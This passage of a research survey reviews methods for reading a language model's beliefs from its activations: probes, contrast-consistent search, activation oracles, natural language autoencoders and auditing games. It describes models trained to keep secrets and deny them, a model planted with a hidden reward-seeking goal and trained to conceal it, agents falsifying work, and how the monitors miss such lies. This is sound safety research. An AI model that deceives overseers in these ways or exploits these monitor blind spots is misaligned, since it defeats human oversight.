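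The Scientist AI's design makes that case less likely, because the Explainer puts much of the system's reasoning into ordinary language. But Bengio and colleagues concede that ELK is "not fully resolved". Their definition of caution allows a network to hold knowledge that it does not put into words, and for safety they rely on the argument that harmful patterns of error are rare.

Bengio has suggested testing whether the Predictor's statements mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. A human simulator could pass this test, as it could many of the proposed tests of factual syntax. A more informative test would use a simulated vault, where developers can always check the diamond's location. They would train a Predictor on records that expose clumsy forgeries, leave out every record that exposes the best ones, and then ask it about cases involving the best forgeries. A confident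 "the diamond is safe" would show that the Predictor is a human simulator. A correct answer would be encouraging, but honesty learned in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, a problem raised in the ARC prize results.

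## Reading beliefs from activations with probes

ARC's reporter exists only on paper, but researchers have long trained a simple relative of it on real language models. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and outputs one piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. Training one usually takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Boston is in the US".
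2. They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer of the network, usually at the last word.
3. They fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. A standard function turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.
4. They test the probe on new statements.

A probe doesn't change the model or rely on its answers, which makes probes attractive for checking a model that may be lying.

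A probe that sorts true statements from false ones has not necessarily found the model's beliefs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that the labels used to train the probe represent what people know. The statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo is labelled false, but a model may have learned that it is true or never have come across the city. Training pushes the probe to match the label either way.

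A probe's score is also hard to interpret. Many probes measure how far a statement's activations lie from a dividing line, and rescaling that distance to between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate statements of that kind. To count as a belief, the score would have to work as a probability and match what the model has learned, even where the model is wrong. It should also correspond to something the model uses, since a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

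### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts by turning each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From the activations for each text, they subtract the average for all texts with the same ending, which removes the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No". They then fit a probe that gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻, and choose its weights to minimise the average of

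(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises hedging.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss at 0.01, so the method finds two groups of answers without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose that in principle doesn't need labels.

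Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. The researchers also tested prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA, one of the models, started to copy the pattern, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seemed to still encode the correct answers when its outputs were false. Most of the other models were not affected by the wrong answers in the prompt, so this result depends largely on UnifiedQA.

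### Why an irrelevant feature can score as well

The case for CCS was that few things inside a model other than truth would satisfy its two conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them perfectly. Suppose one probe tracks truth and another only tracks whether the question contains a number:

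| Question | Truth probe, p⁺ / p⁻ | Number probe, p⁺ / p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Does 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Does 2 + 2 = 4? | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

In every row, each probe's two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both probes have a loss of zero. The loss cannot favour truth because it only compares the two answers to the same question.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find the number probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could express it. In practice, the result depends on which feature is most prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), CCS relies on the implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the subtraction removes the difference between "Yes" and "No".

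Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted that opinion.

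In another test, the prompt showed that Alice answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not give her opinion on the case at hand. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods that also use no labels stayed accurate.

A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a small human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem, because people's opinions are consistent too. Anyone who thinks a review is positive also thinks it isn't negative, so adding more consistency rules would not rule out a probe that reports Alice's opinion. They acknowledge that some of these probes may have detected something cruder, such as whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

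### Early tests on models that answer wrongly

By late 2023, researchers had built test cases in which they knew both the truth and the model's false answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, with "Bob" in the prompt, the models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

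"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" studies models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. Only Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, show which one it learned.

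The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The best probe, trained on labeled pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% of the gap. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

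CCS recovered 54% in the same test. Because it needs no labels, it can also be trained on the hard questions, but training it on all the questions cut the figure to 15%. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, while some on later layers matched the model's false output.

These models were fairly easy cases because answering for Alice still required the truth and the fine-tuning changed them only slightly. When the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, the best probe's recovery on the hard questions fell from 76% to 69% in the models they compared.

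In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a version of ARC's vault out of short computer programs. One part of each program protects a diamond and another tries to steal it. Three measurements then check the vault's contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one example, the thief leaves behind a rock as hard as a diamond, and other code has already rigged the remaining two measurements. A detector has to tell cases like this from ones where the diamond is still in the vault, using only labels from simple programs where the measurements are always right.

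One technique uses failed tampering. If the vault measures as hard but not shiny, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers therefore trained a probe to recognise contradictory measurements, then applied it to cases where all three measurements agreed.

Results varied widely across the four datasets:

- On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines.
- On stories about an AI that might fake its profits, the contradiction probe did best but was far from perfect. Some baselines tended to rate fakes above real successes.
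- On a deliberately artificial text-editing task, the contradiction probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true labels.
- On programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, the simple baselines did better than the probes.

The last dataset is the closest to a problem developers have, although its inputs were unrealistic because they included the tests. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores on it mainly to the models being poor at judging programs.

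### Self-made labels and easy questions

Two ideas from this period carried on: using a model's own consistency in place of labels, and training on easy questions in the hope that the result works on hard ones. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took the first much further than CCS. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, fine-tunes the whole model on labels that it generated itself. It searches for a set of labels with a high score on

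α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model already understands. The second part is needed because labelling every statement "true" would also be very predictable. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally accepting one that lowers it.

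On grade-school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, the method matched training on correct labels. It also worked on a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. But when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. The method can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model, a limitation that the "Banana" test also revealed in CCS.

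Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such results may be too optimistic because of the datasets usually used for testing. In those datasets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested both unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy questions. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining techniques helped only partly. Safety checks could easily face all three at once. For example, an operator reviewing an AI agent's plans might find that nearly all are harmless, that the most noticeable difference between them is how confidently the agent describes them, and that nobody can say for certain whether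 some would do harm.

Most probes have trouble with questions that have no definite answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no evidence for this or its negation, so a sensible probe might give both a probability near 0. CCS would give that a loss of about 1, a hundred times the loss for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Across 16 models, the researchers found that the activations do not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites, and that statements like this one produce a third signal. Common probes did not transfer reliably and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly.

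Another approach gets a usable probability that a claim is true without looking at activations. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares how likely a model finds the same claim after a prompt for factual statements and after a prompt for false ones. In simplified form, if the claim is twice as likely after the first prompt, and true and false claims are equally common, its probability of being true is 2/3. Effects shared by both prompts, such as rare words making a claim less likely, tend to cancel out. Across eight languages, the method's average calibration error was 0.115, the lowest of the ten methods compared. However, its AUROC was only 0.78 in English and 0.58 in Hindi, and after a prompt for factual statements, a model may predict what people present as fact.

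### Probes for deception

A probe can also detect lying directly, without first detecting the truth and comparing it with the model's answer. Researchers instruct a model to be honest in some examples and deceptive in others, and train the probe to tell the two apart. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained this way in 2025 reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from the training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that researchers doing such work stressed that the probes are not yet robust.

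A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the false-alarm rates an operator would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. An operator monitoring 100,000 neutral turns at the 1% setting would get about 1,000 false alarms and still miss about four in five of the runs that contained falsification. A combined probe that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

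The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records afterwards. The probe therefore measured how deceptive the records looked to GLM-4.7-Flash, and could not have read what the agents knew. Such a probe is useful for auditing, but it offers little protection against a lie that leaves no trace in the record.

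When a truth probe fails on a lying model, the training examples may be at fault. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares probes trained only in contexts without deception with probes trained on a mixture of contexts with and without it. On deceptive answers, the probes trained without deception scored close to 0 at the model's final layer, ranking nearly every false statement above every true one. The probes trained on the mixture scored 1.000 at the same layer, even for a model that reward training had led to answer falsely every time. The model's activations still encoded the truth, but the probes trained without deception had apparently learned to track the model's answer instead, an ambiguity that Mallen and colleagues had noticed in Alice's prompts. Training on a mixture requires researchers to have known lies to include. None of these results cover a model that developers have trained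 against the probe itself, which raises further problems.

### What a model represents and what it answers

Developers rarely deploy a pretrained model without further training, so it matters how that training affects the link between the model's activations and its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared activations and answers in six pretrained models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

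One task was to judge whether a statement containing "not" is true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock measured performance by d′, which rises with AUROC. A d′ of zero is chance performance, a negative value means the model tends to rank false statements above true ones, and the maximum for this test is 4.54. A d′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and −0.88 to about 0.27.

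| Model | Probe before post-training | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probe was perfect for all four models, but two of them answered badly until post-training fixed their answers. Two Gemma models improved similarly, although they rarely replied with "True" or "False" before post-training.

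A second result suggests that truth probes can track something other than truth. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without "not", which models such as OLMo 2 and Apertus judge almost perfectly. When applied to the negated statements, the probe tended to rank false statements above true ones in both pretrained models, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not". After the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly, though only weakly in OLMo 2.

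Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers were often close to chance or worse, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the probes' success does not show that the models knew who had written each text. The probes may have found ordinary features of style that the models had never combined into a judgement.

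To see what sets the direction of such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 examples of news articles correctly labelled as written by people or by AI. The model's answers became nearly perfect on new articles of the same kind, with a d′ of 4.28, but fell below chance on short chat messages, with a d′ of −0.58. When the same examples were given random labels, d′ was 0.13 on the articles and −0.21 on the chats. On the chats, the answers of the model trained with correct labels closely followed the output of a probe for AI-written news, although the features that mark AI-written news tend to mark human-written chats.

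Correct labels on one kind of text had thus taught the model to answer from a feature that was misleading on other kinds, though valid on that one. Training a reporter on cases that people can judge carries the same risk, even when every label is right. Laubrock also swapped activations between versions of a model and found that, from about the middle of the network onward, the change was mostly at the positions after the text, where the model forms its answer. This suggests probing the text itself as well as the point where the model answers. But the experiment did not reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's official post-training, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

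### Truth, popular opinion or what a person would say

Tests can rule out some of the things a probe might be reading. Bob's prompts show whether it follows the model's output, and questions about common misconceptions show whether it follows popular opinion, provided that experts know the right answer. Neither test detects a probe that tracks what a well-informed person would believe. Such a probe is wrong only where experts are wrong, as they were about the cause of stomach ulcers before the 1980s, or where somebody has deceived them, as with a perfect photograph of the diamond. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think the model knows.

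Collin Burns, one of CCS's inventors, suggested in 2022 that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that the list could be very long because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Methods that translate activations into sentences make these features easier to read, but someone would still have to decide whose belief each sentence expresses.

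Mallen and colleagues argue that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the probe and the model are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of questions, and only about 1.2% of those shared answers will be wrong. If the probe tracks human judgement and the model has learned to say what people expect, their errors will coincide, and the shared answers will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as the model's answers alone.

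## Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only one question, which researchers have to choose before they train it. ARC's reporter was meant to answer any question about another model's internal state, and two recent tools come closer to that than probes do. Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations, while natural language autoencoders describe activations without being given a question. Both produce fluent sentences whether or not those sentences are based on the activations, so users need a way to check that an output isn't just a plausible guess.

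### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. To use it, they follow four steps:

1. They run the studied model on a text and record its activations at one layer, which gives one list of numbers (a vector) for each token.
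2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder for each vector, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?"
3. At an early layer of the oracle, they add each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

If *h* is the oracle's own activation and *v* the recorded vector, the third step replaces *h* with

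h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of *h*. The rescaling gives every recorded vector the same strength relative to the oracle's own activation, whichever layer it came from.

Karvonen and colleagues train the oracle on about a million questions whose answers they already know. In about 600,000 of these, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the recorded position. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 64,000 are about instructions the studied model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Training takes about ten hours on one graphics chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

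Most of these answers come from the text itself, so human misjudgements affect them less than they would affect the labels for ARC's reporter. But the labels for "Is this statement true?" still reflect what people know, so an oracle could fit them by becoming a human simulator.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Testing such a tool requires a model that knows something it will not say. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds:

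- **A word.** The model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word does not appear in its training data either.
- **A user attribute.** The model gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender.
- **A rule.** The model obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, and refuses to reveal what the instruction says.

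The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets. When they let the first model choose which word to give hints about, for instance, it chose the secret one. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret, with or without help from various techniques.

Some techniques used the model's internals, including the logit lens, which applies the network's final word-predicting step to activations from a middle layer, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few learned features. When the auditor's prompts demanded the secret outright, the best of these techniques found the word 4% of the time and the rule 52% of the time. Methods that only exchange text with the model did much better on the rule and the user's gender, which the best of them found more than 90% of the time, but they also did poorly on the word.

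Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct demand for its secret without using the secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations. When the model needed the secret to answer an ordinary request, information from its internals helped the auditor considerably in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before it learned any secret, generally did not help.

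Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle raised the success rates to 21% for the word and 59% for the rule, using a single question each time. It did at least as well as the best conversational method on the word and the user's gender, but far worse on the rule. On this benchmark, an auditor who can talk to the model should usually start by doing so. This might not hold for models that keep secrets more robustly, since the benchmark's models learned theirs in one round of fine-tuning.

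Simple training can also make internal methods look more effective than they are. In an early version of the benchmark, the training data for the word and gender models did not include unrelated conversations. The secret then left such strong traces in the activations that finding the word was unrealistically easy.

### Reading or guessing

An oracle can give the right answer even if it learns nothing from the activations beyond what the text reveals. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, so the oracle may reconstruct those words and answer from them. Researchers call this text inversion. The oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge.

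Karvonen and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The answer was not in the text, and the oracle had not been trained on the biographies. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore getting some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong, and they seldom expressed doubt because nobody had trained them to.

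Others soon tried the published oracles on safety problems. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, from March 2026, describes a test that kept the words the same and changed only the model's internal state. The researchers gave a model math problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement, then collected 54 passages, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning in both conditions. An oracle that read the model's state should have distinguished the conditions at least some of the time. The tested oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing measurement. Even when nothing was missing, it reported a gap 59% of the time.

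The same researchers found other problems:

- Of the oracle's answers to 77 questions about a model's reasoning, 49.4% were vague or generic.
- The oracle was poor at detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, although the researchers tested it on its own training data.
- An oracle made from a Chinese model, Qwen3, seemed to uncover facts that Qwen3 censors, for example about the Tiananmen Square massacre. But it revealed them even more readily when it received no activations at all. It knew the facts already, and oracle training had apparently loosened the censorship.

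In a more encouraging result, the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the concept of a pirate, so slightly that its text barely changed. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the text did not. The oracles can therefore read some of a model's internal state, but they are unreliable on the finer questions an auditor would ask.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends training on text that the studied model wrote and choosing questions that cannot be answered from nearby words. These changes reduced vague and invented answers by a modest but significant amount.

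It is also unclear how much the training adds. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the passage it came from. An AI agent looks up the stored activations most similar to a new one, reads their passages and works out what they have in common. This method needs no training, yet it covered 1.6 times as much of a text's main content as an activation oracle and was better at finding secrets. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained readers do not yet extract significant insights beyond what a search of their training data would give. A search also lets a person check the passages behind each conclusion, which an oracle does not provide.

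### Oracles with blind spots

An auditor might expect an oracle to work best if it trains on activations from the suspect model itself. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, trained an oracle on each copy, and compared how often the oracles named the hidden word:

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Hidden word named exactly |
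|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models fine-tuned only on examples of giving hints. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

A linear probe could still find the hidden word in the failing oracles' internal activations, even when it was missing from their answers. *When activation oracles learn not to read*, the researchers' own summary, reports that disabling the oracle's middle-to-late layers restored the answer, and that failing oracles were usually confident. The oracle may have learned to ignore traces of the hidden word because they were present throughout training but were never the answer to a question.

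An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. Training the oracle on a version of the model from before it could have learned the secret may avoid the problem, but developers auditing a real model may not know when it learned a secret.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle's user has to know what to ask, and the question itself can prompt a plausible story. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool developed at Anthropic that needs no question. It has two parts, both made from copies of the studied model. The verbalizer, V, turns an activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, R, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

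‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The researchers report success as the share of the variation in activations that the rebuilt versions capture. Guessing the average activation every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then improves reconstruction, with a penalty if the verbalizer's writing drifts too far from its initial style.

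The design closely resembles the most common winning idea in ARC's 2022 contest, so it faces ARC's objection that the wording might contain a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the meaning rather than the exact words. They still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

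The tool has helped explain a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose replies had not. Someone using an oracle would have had to think of asking about Russian.

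The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", and the description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, edited related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these two activations to the model's own changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

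In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd numbers much more common. This result is harder to dismiss than the rhyme result because the edit did not contain the answer.

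An important use of these descriptions is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 points in each of many transcripts and looked for descriptions that mentioned a test. They found at least one in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the measure tracks suspicion. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

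### When a description identifies but does not explain

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean royal records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The descriptions got broad themes right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved.

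False claims can help reconstruction. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. For example, a claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates roughly what the passage is about.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this weakness is built into the method. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man in the red hat" may pick out one guest at a party without explaining why he is there.

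Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "safe" and "stolen" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The rebuilt activations and the score would not change. The initial summaries and the penalty for drifting from them keep the words tied to their ordinary meanings, but neither checks a description against what the model is doing.

In ARC's vault example, an autoencoder would still have an advantage over a human simulator. If the predictor's activations differ between the real diamond and a perfect photograph of it, training rewards the autoencoder for describing the two cases differently. But it could do that by mentioning the lighting, without ever writing that the diamond is gone.

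Šekrst and Geld prefer explanations that researchers can test by changing the model's internals and checking whether its output changes as predicted. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with the feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it was using the state feature to find the capital.

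Anthropic's experiment with the odd number has a similar form. Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows a causal link between the activation and the model's choice, but dispute that it reveals a belief about rewards. The activation might instead represent the instructions or a leaning towards a certain kind of answer, and the same edit would affect any of these. Likewise, an activation that tracked how artificial a prompt looks would behave much like one that represented the belief "this is a test".

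Showing that a description is wrong is difficult too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. That is an unlikely account of the model's computation, but the paper cannot rule it out and so does not call it false.

For now, the descriptions are most useful as leads to check by other means, as the researchers did with the Russian replies. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Activation oracles also have blind spots, so a clean description is not proof that nothing is wrong with the model. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who hear of a tool that reveals a model's thoughts will treat it as proof.

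### Training a model to name what influenced it

Developers can also train the model itself to report what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, do this for information supplied with a question, such as a user's suggestion or a search result. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney. If the model answers "Sydney", the researchers ask again four times without the suggestion:

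- If it answers "Sydney" at most once, the suggestion influenced the original answer.
- If it answers "Sydney" at least three times, it would probably have said so anyway, and the suggestion did not count.
- If it answers "Sydney" twice, they discard the case.

Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of how often it credits information that influenced it and how often it avoids crediting information that did not. Chance is 0.50. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and wrongly credited 23% of those that had not, so its score was (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, the best among 11 frontier models. Nine of the 11 acknowledged an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases.

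The training method, CREDIT, fine-tunes a model on its own responses. It rewrites the closing statement of what the answer relied on so that it agrees with the test, and leaves the reasoning and answer unchanged. Across four open models, the balanced accuracy of these statements rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When a model was instead trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final statements stayed at 0.50.

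The trained models still make many mistakes. One version of Qwen3-8B was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases, or about one in six, mostly because it failed to distinguish agreeing with a source from depending on it. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at crediting other kinds of sources. Training on four kinds of sources generalized only partly to new kinds.

CREDIT's labels have an advantage over those for ARC's reporter because they come from the model's own behaviour, so nobody has to judge what the model knows. A model that named only the influences a person would expect would often be marked wrong. But the test works only for influences that researchers can remove from the prompt. It cannot label the influence of a goal stored in the model's weights, because changing the prompt does not remove the goal.

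## Auditing models with a planted goal

Researchers can test a method for finding goals stored in a model's weights by planting a goal themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a goal, and other teams try to find out what it is without being told.

Testers who plant a goal in a model can check auditors' answers against it. If an auditor examines an ordinary model and reports nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the auditor may have missed one. A report of a hidden goal is also hard to check, because the same behaviour is compatible with many goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. With planted goals, testers can count how many the auditors miss. If they include some models without a planted goal, they can also count false alarms.

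### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around a chatbot that seeks high scores from reward models. A reward model is a second AI system that learns to imitate human judgement and scores a chatbot's replies during training. Its judgement is imperfect, so a chatbot that wants high scores can exploit its mistakes. The researchers planted this goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

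1. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, even for an omelette.
2. They trained the model on AI-written documents stating that reward models really have these biases.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.
4. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

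The five biases omitted from the later training show whether the model learned a goal or only 47 habits. The model had read about all 52 biases, and it exploited omitted ones as well as new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. All these behaviours have in common is that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. In the expected-utility formula, the documents changed the model's P, and the later training gave it a U under which all of that knowledge was useful.

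Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three also received a representative sample of its training data. After some open-ended investigation, the researchers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to name systematic errors in reward models as the cause and identify the 52 biases.

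The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The key step was finding the small part of the data that described the biases. Teams could then read the full list in that data or prompt the model for everything it had learned about reward-model biases.

Several methods gave the auditors clues:

| Method | What it revealed |
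|---|---|
| Chatting with the model | Many quirks, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, with vague explanations |
| Asking it to rate its own personality | A score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter) |
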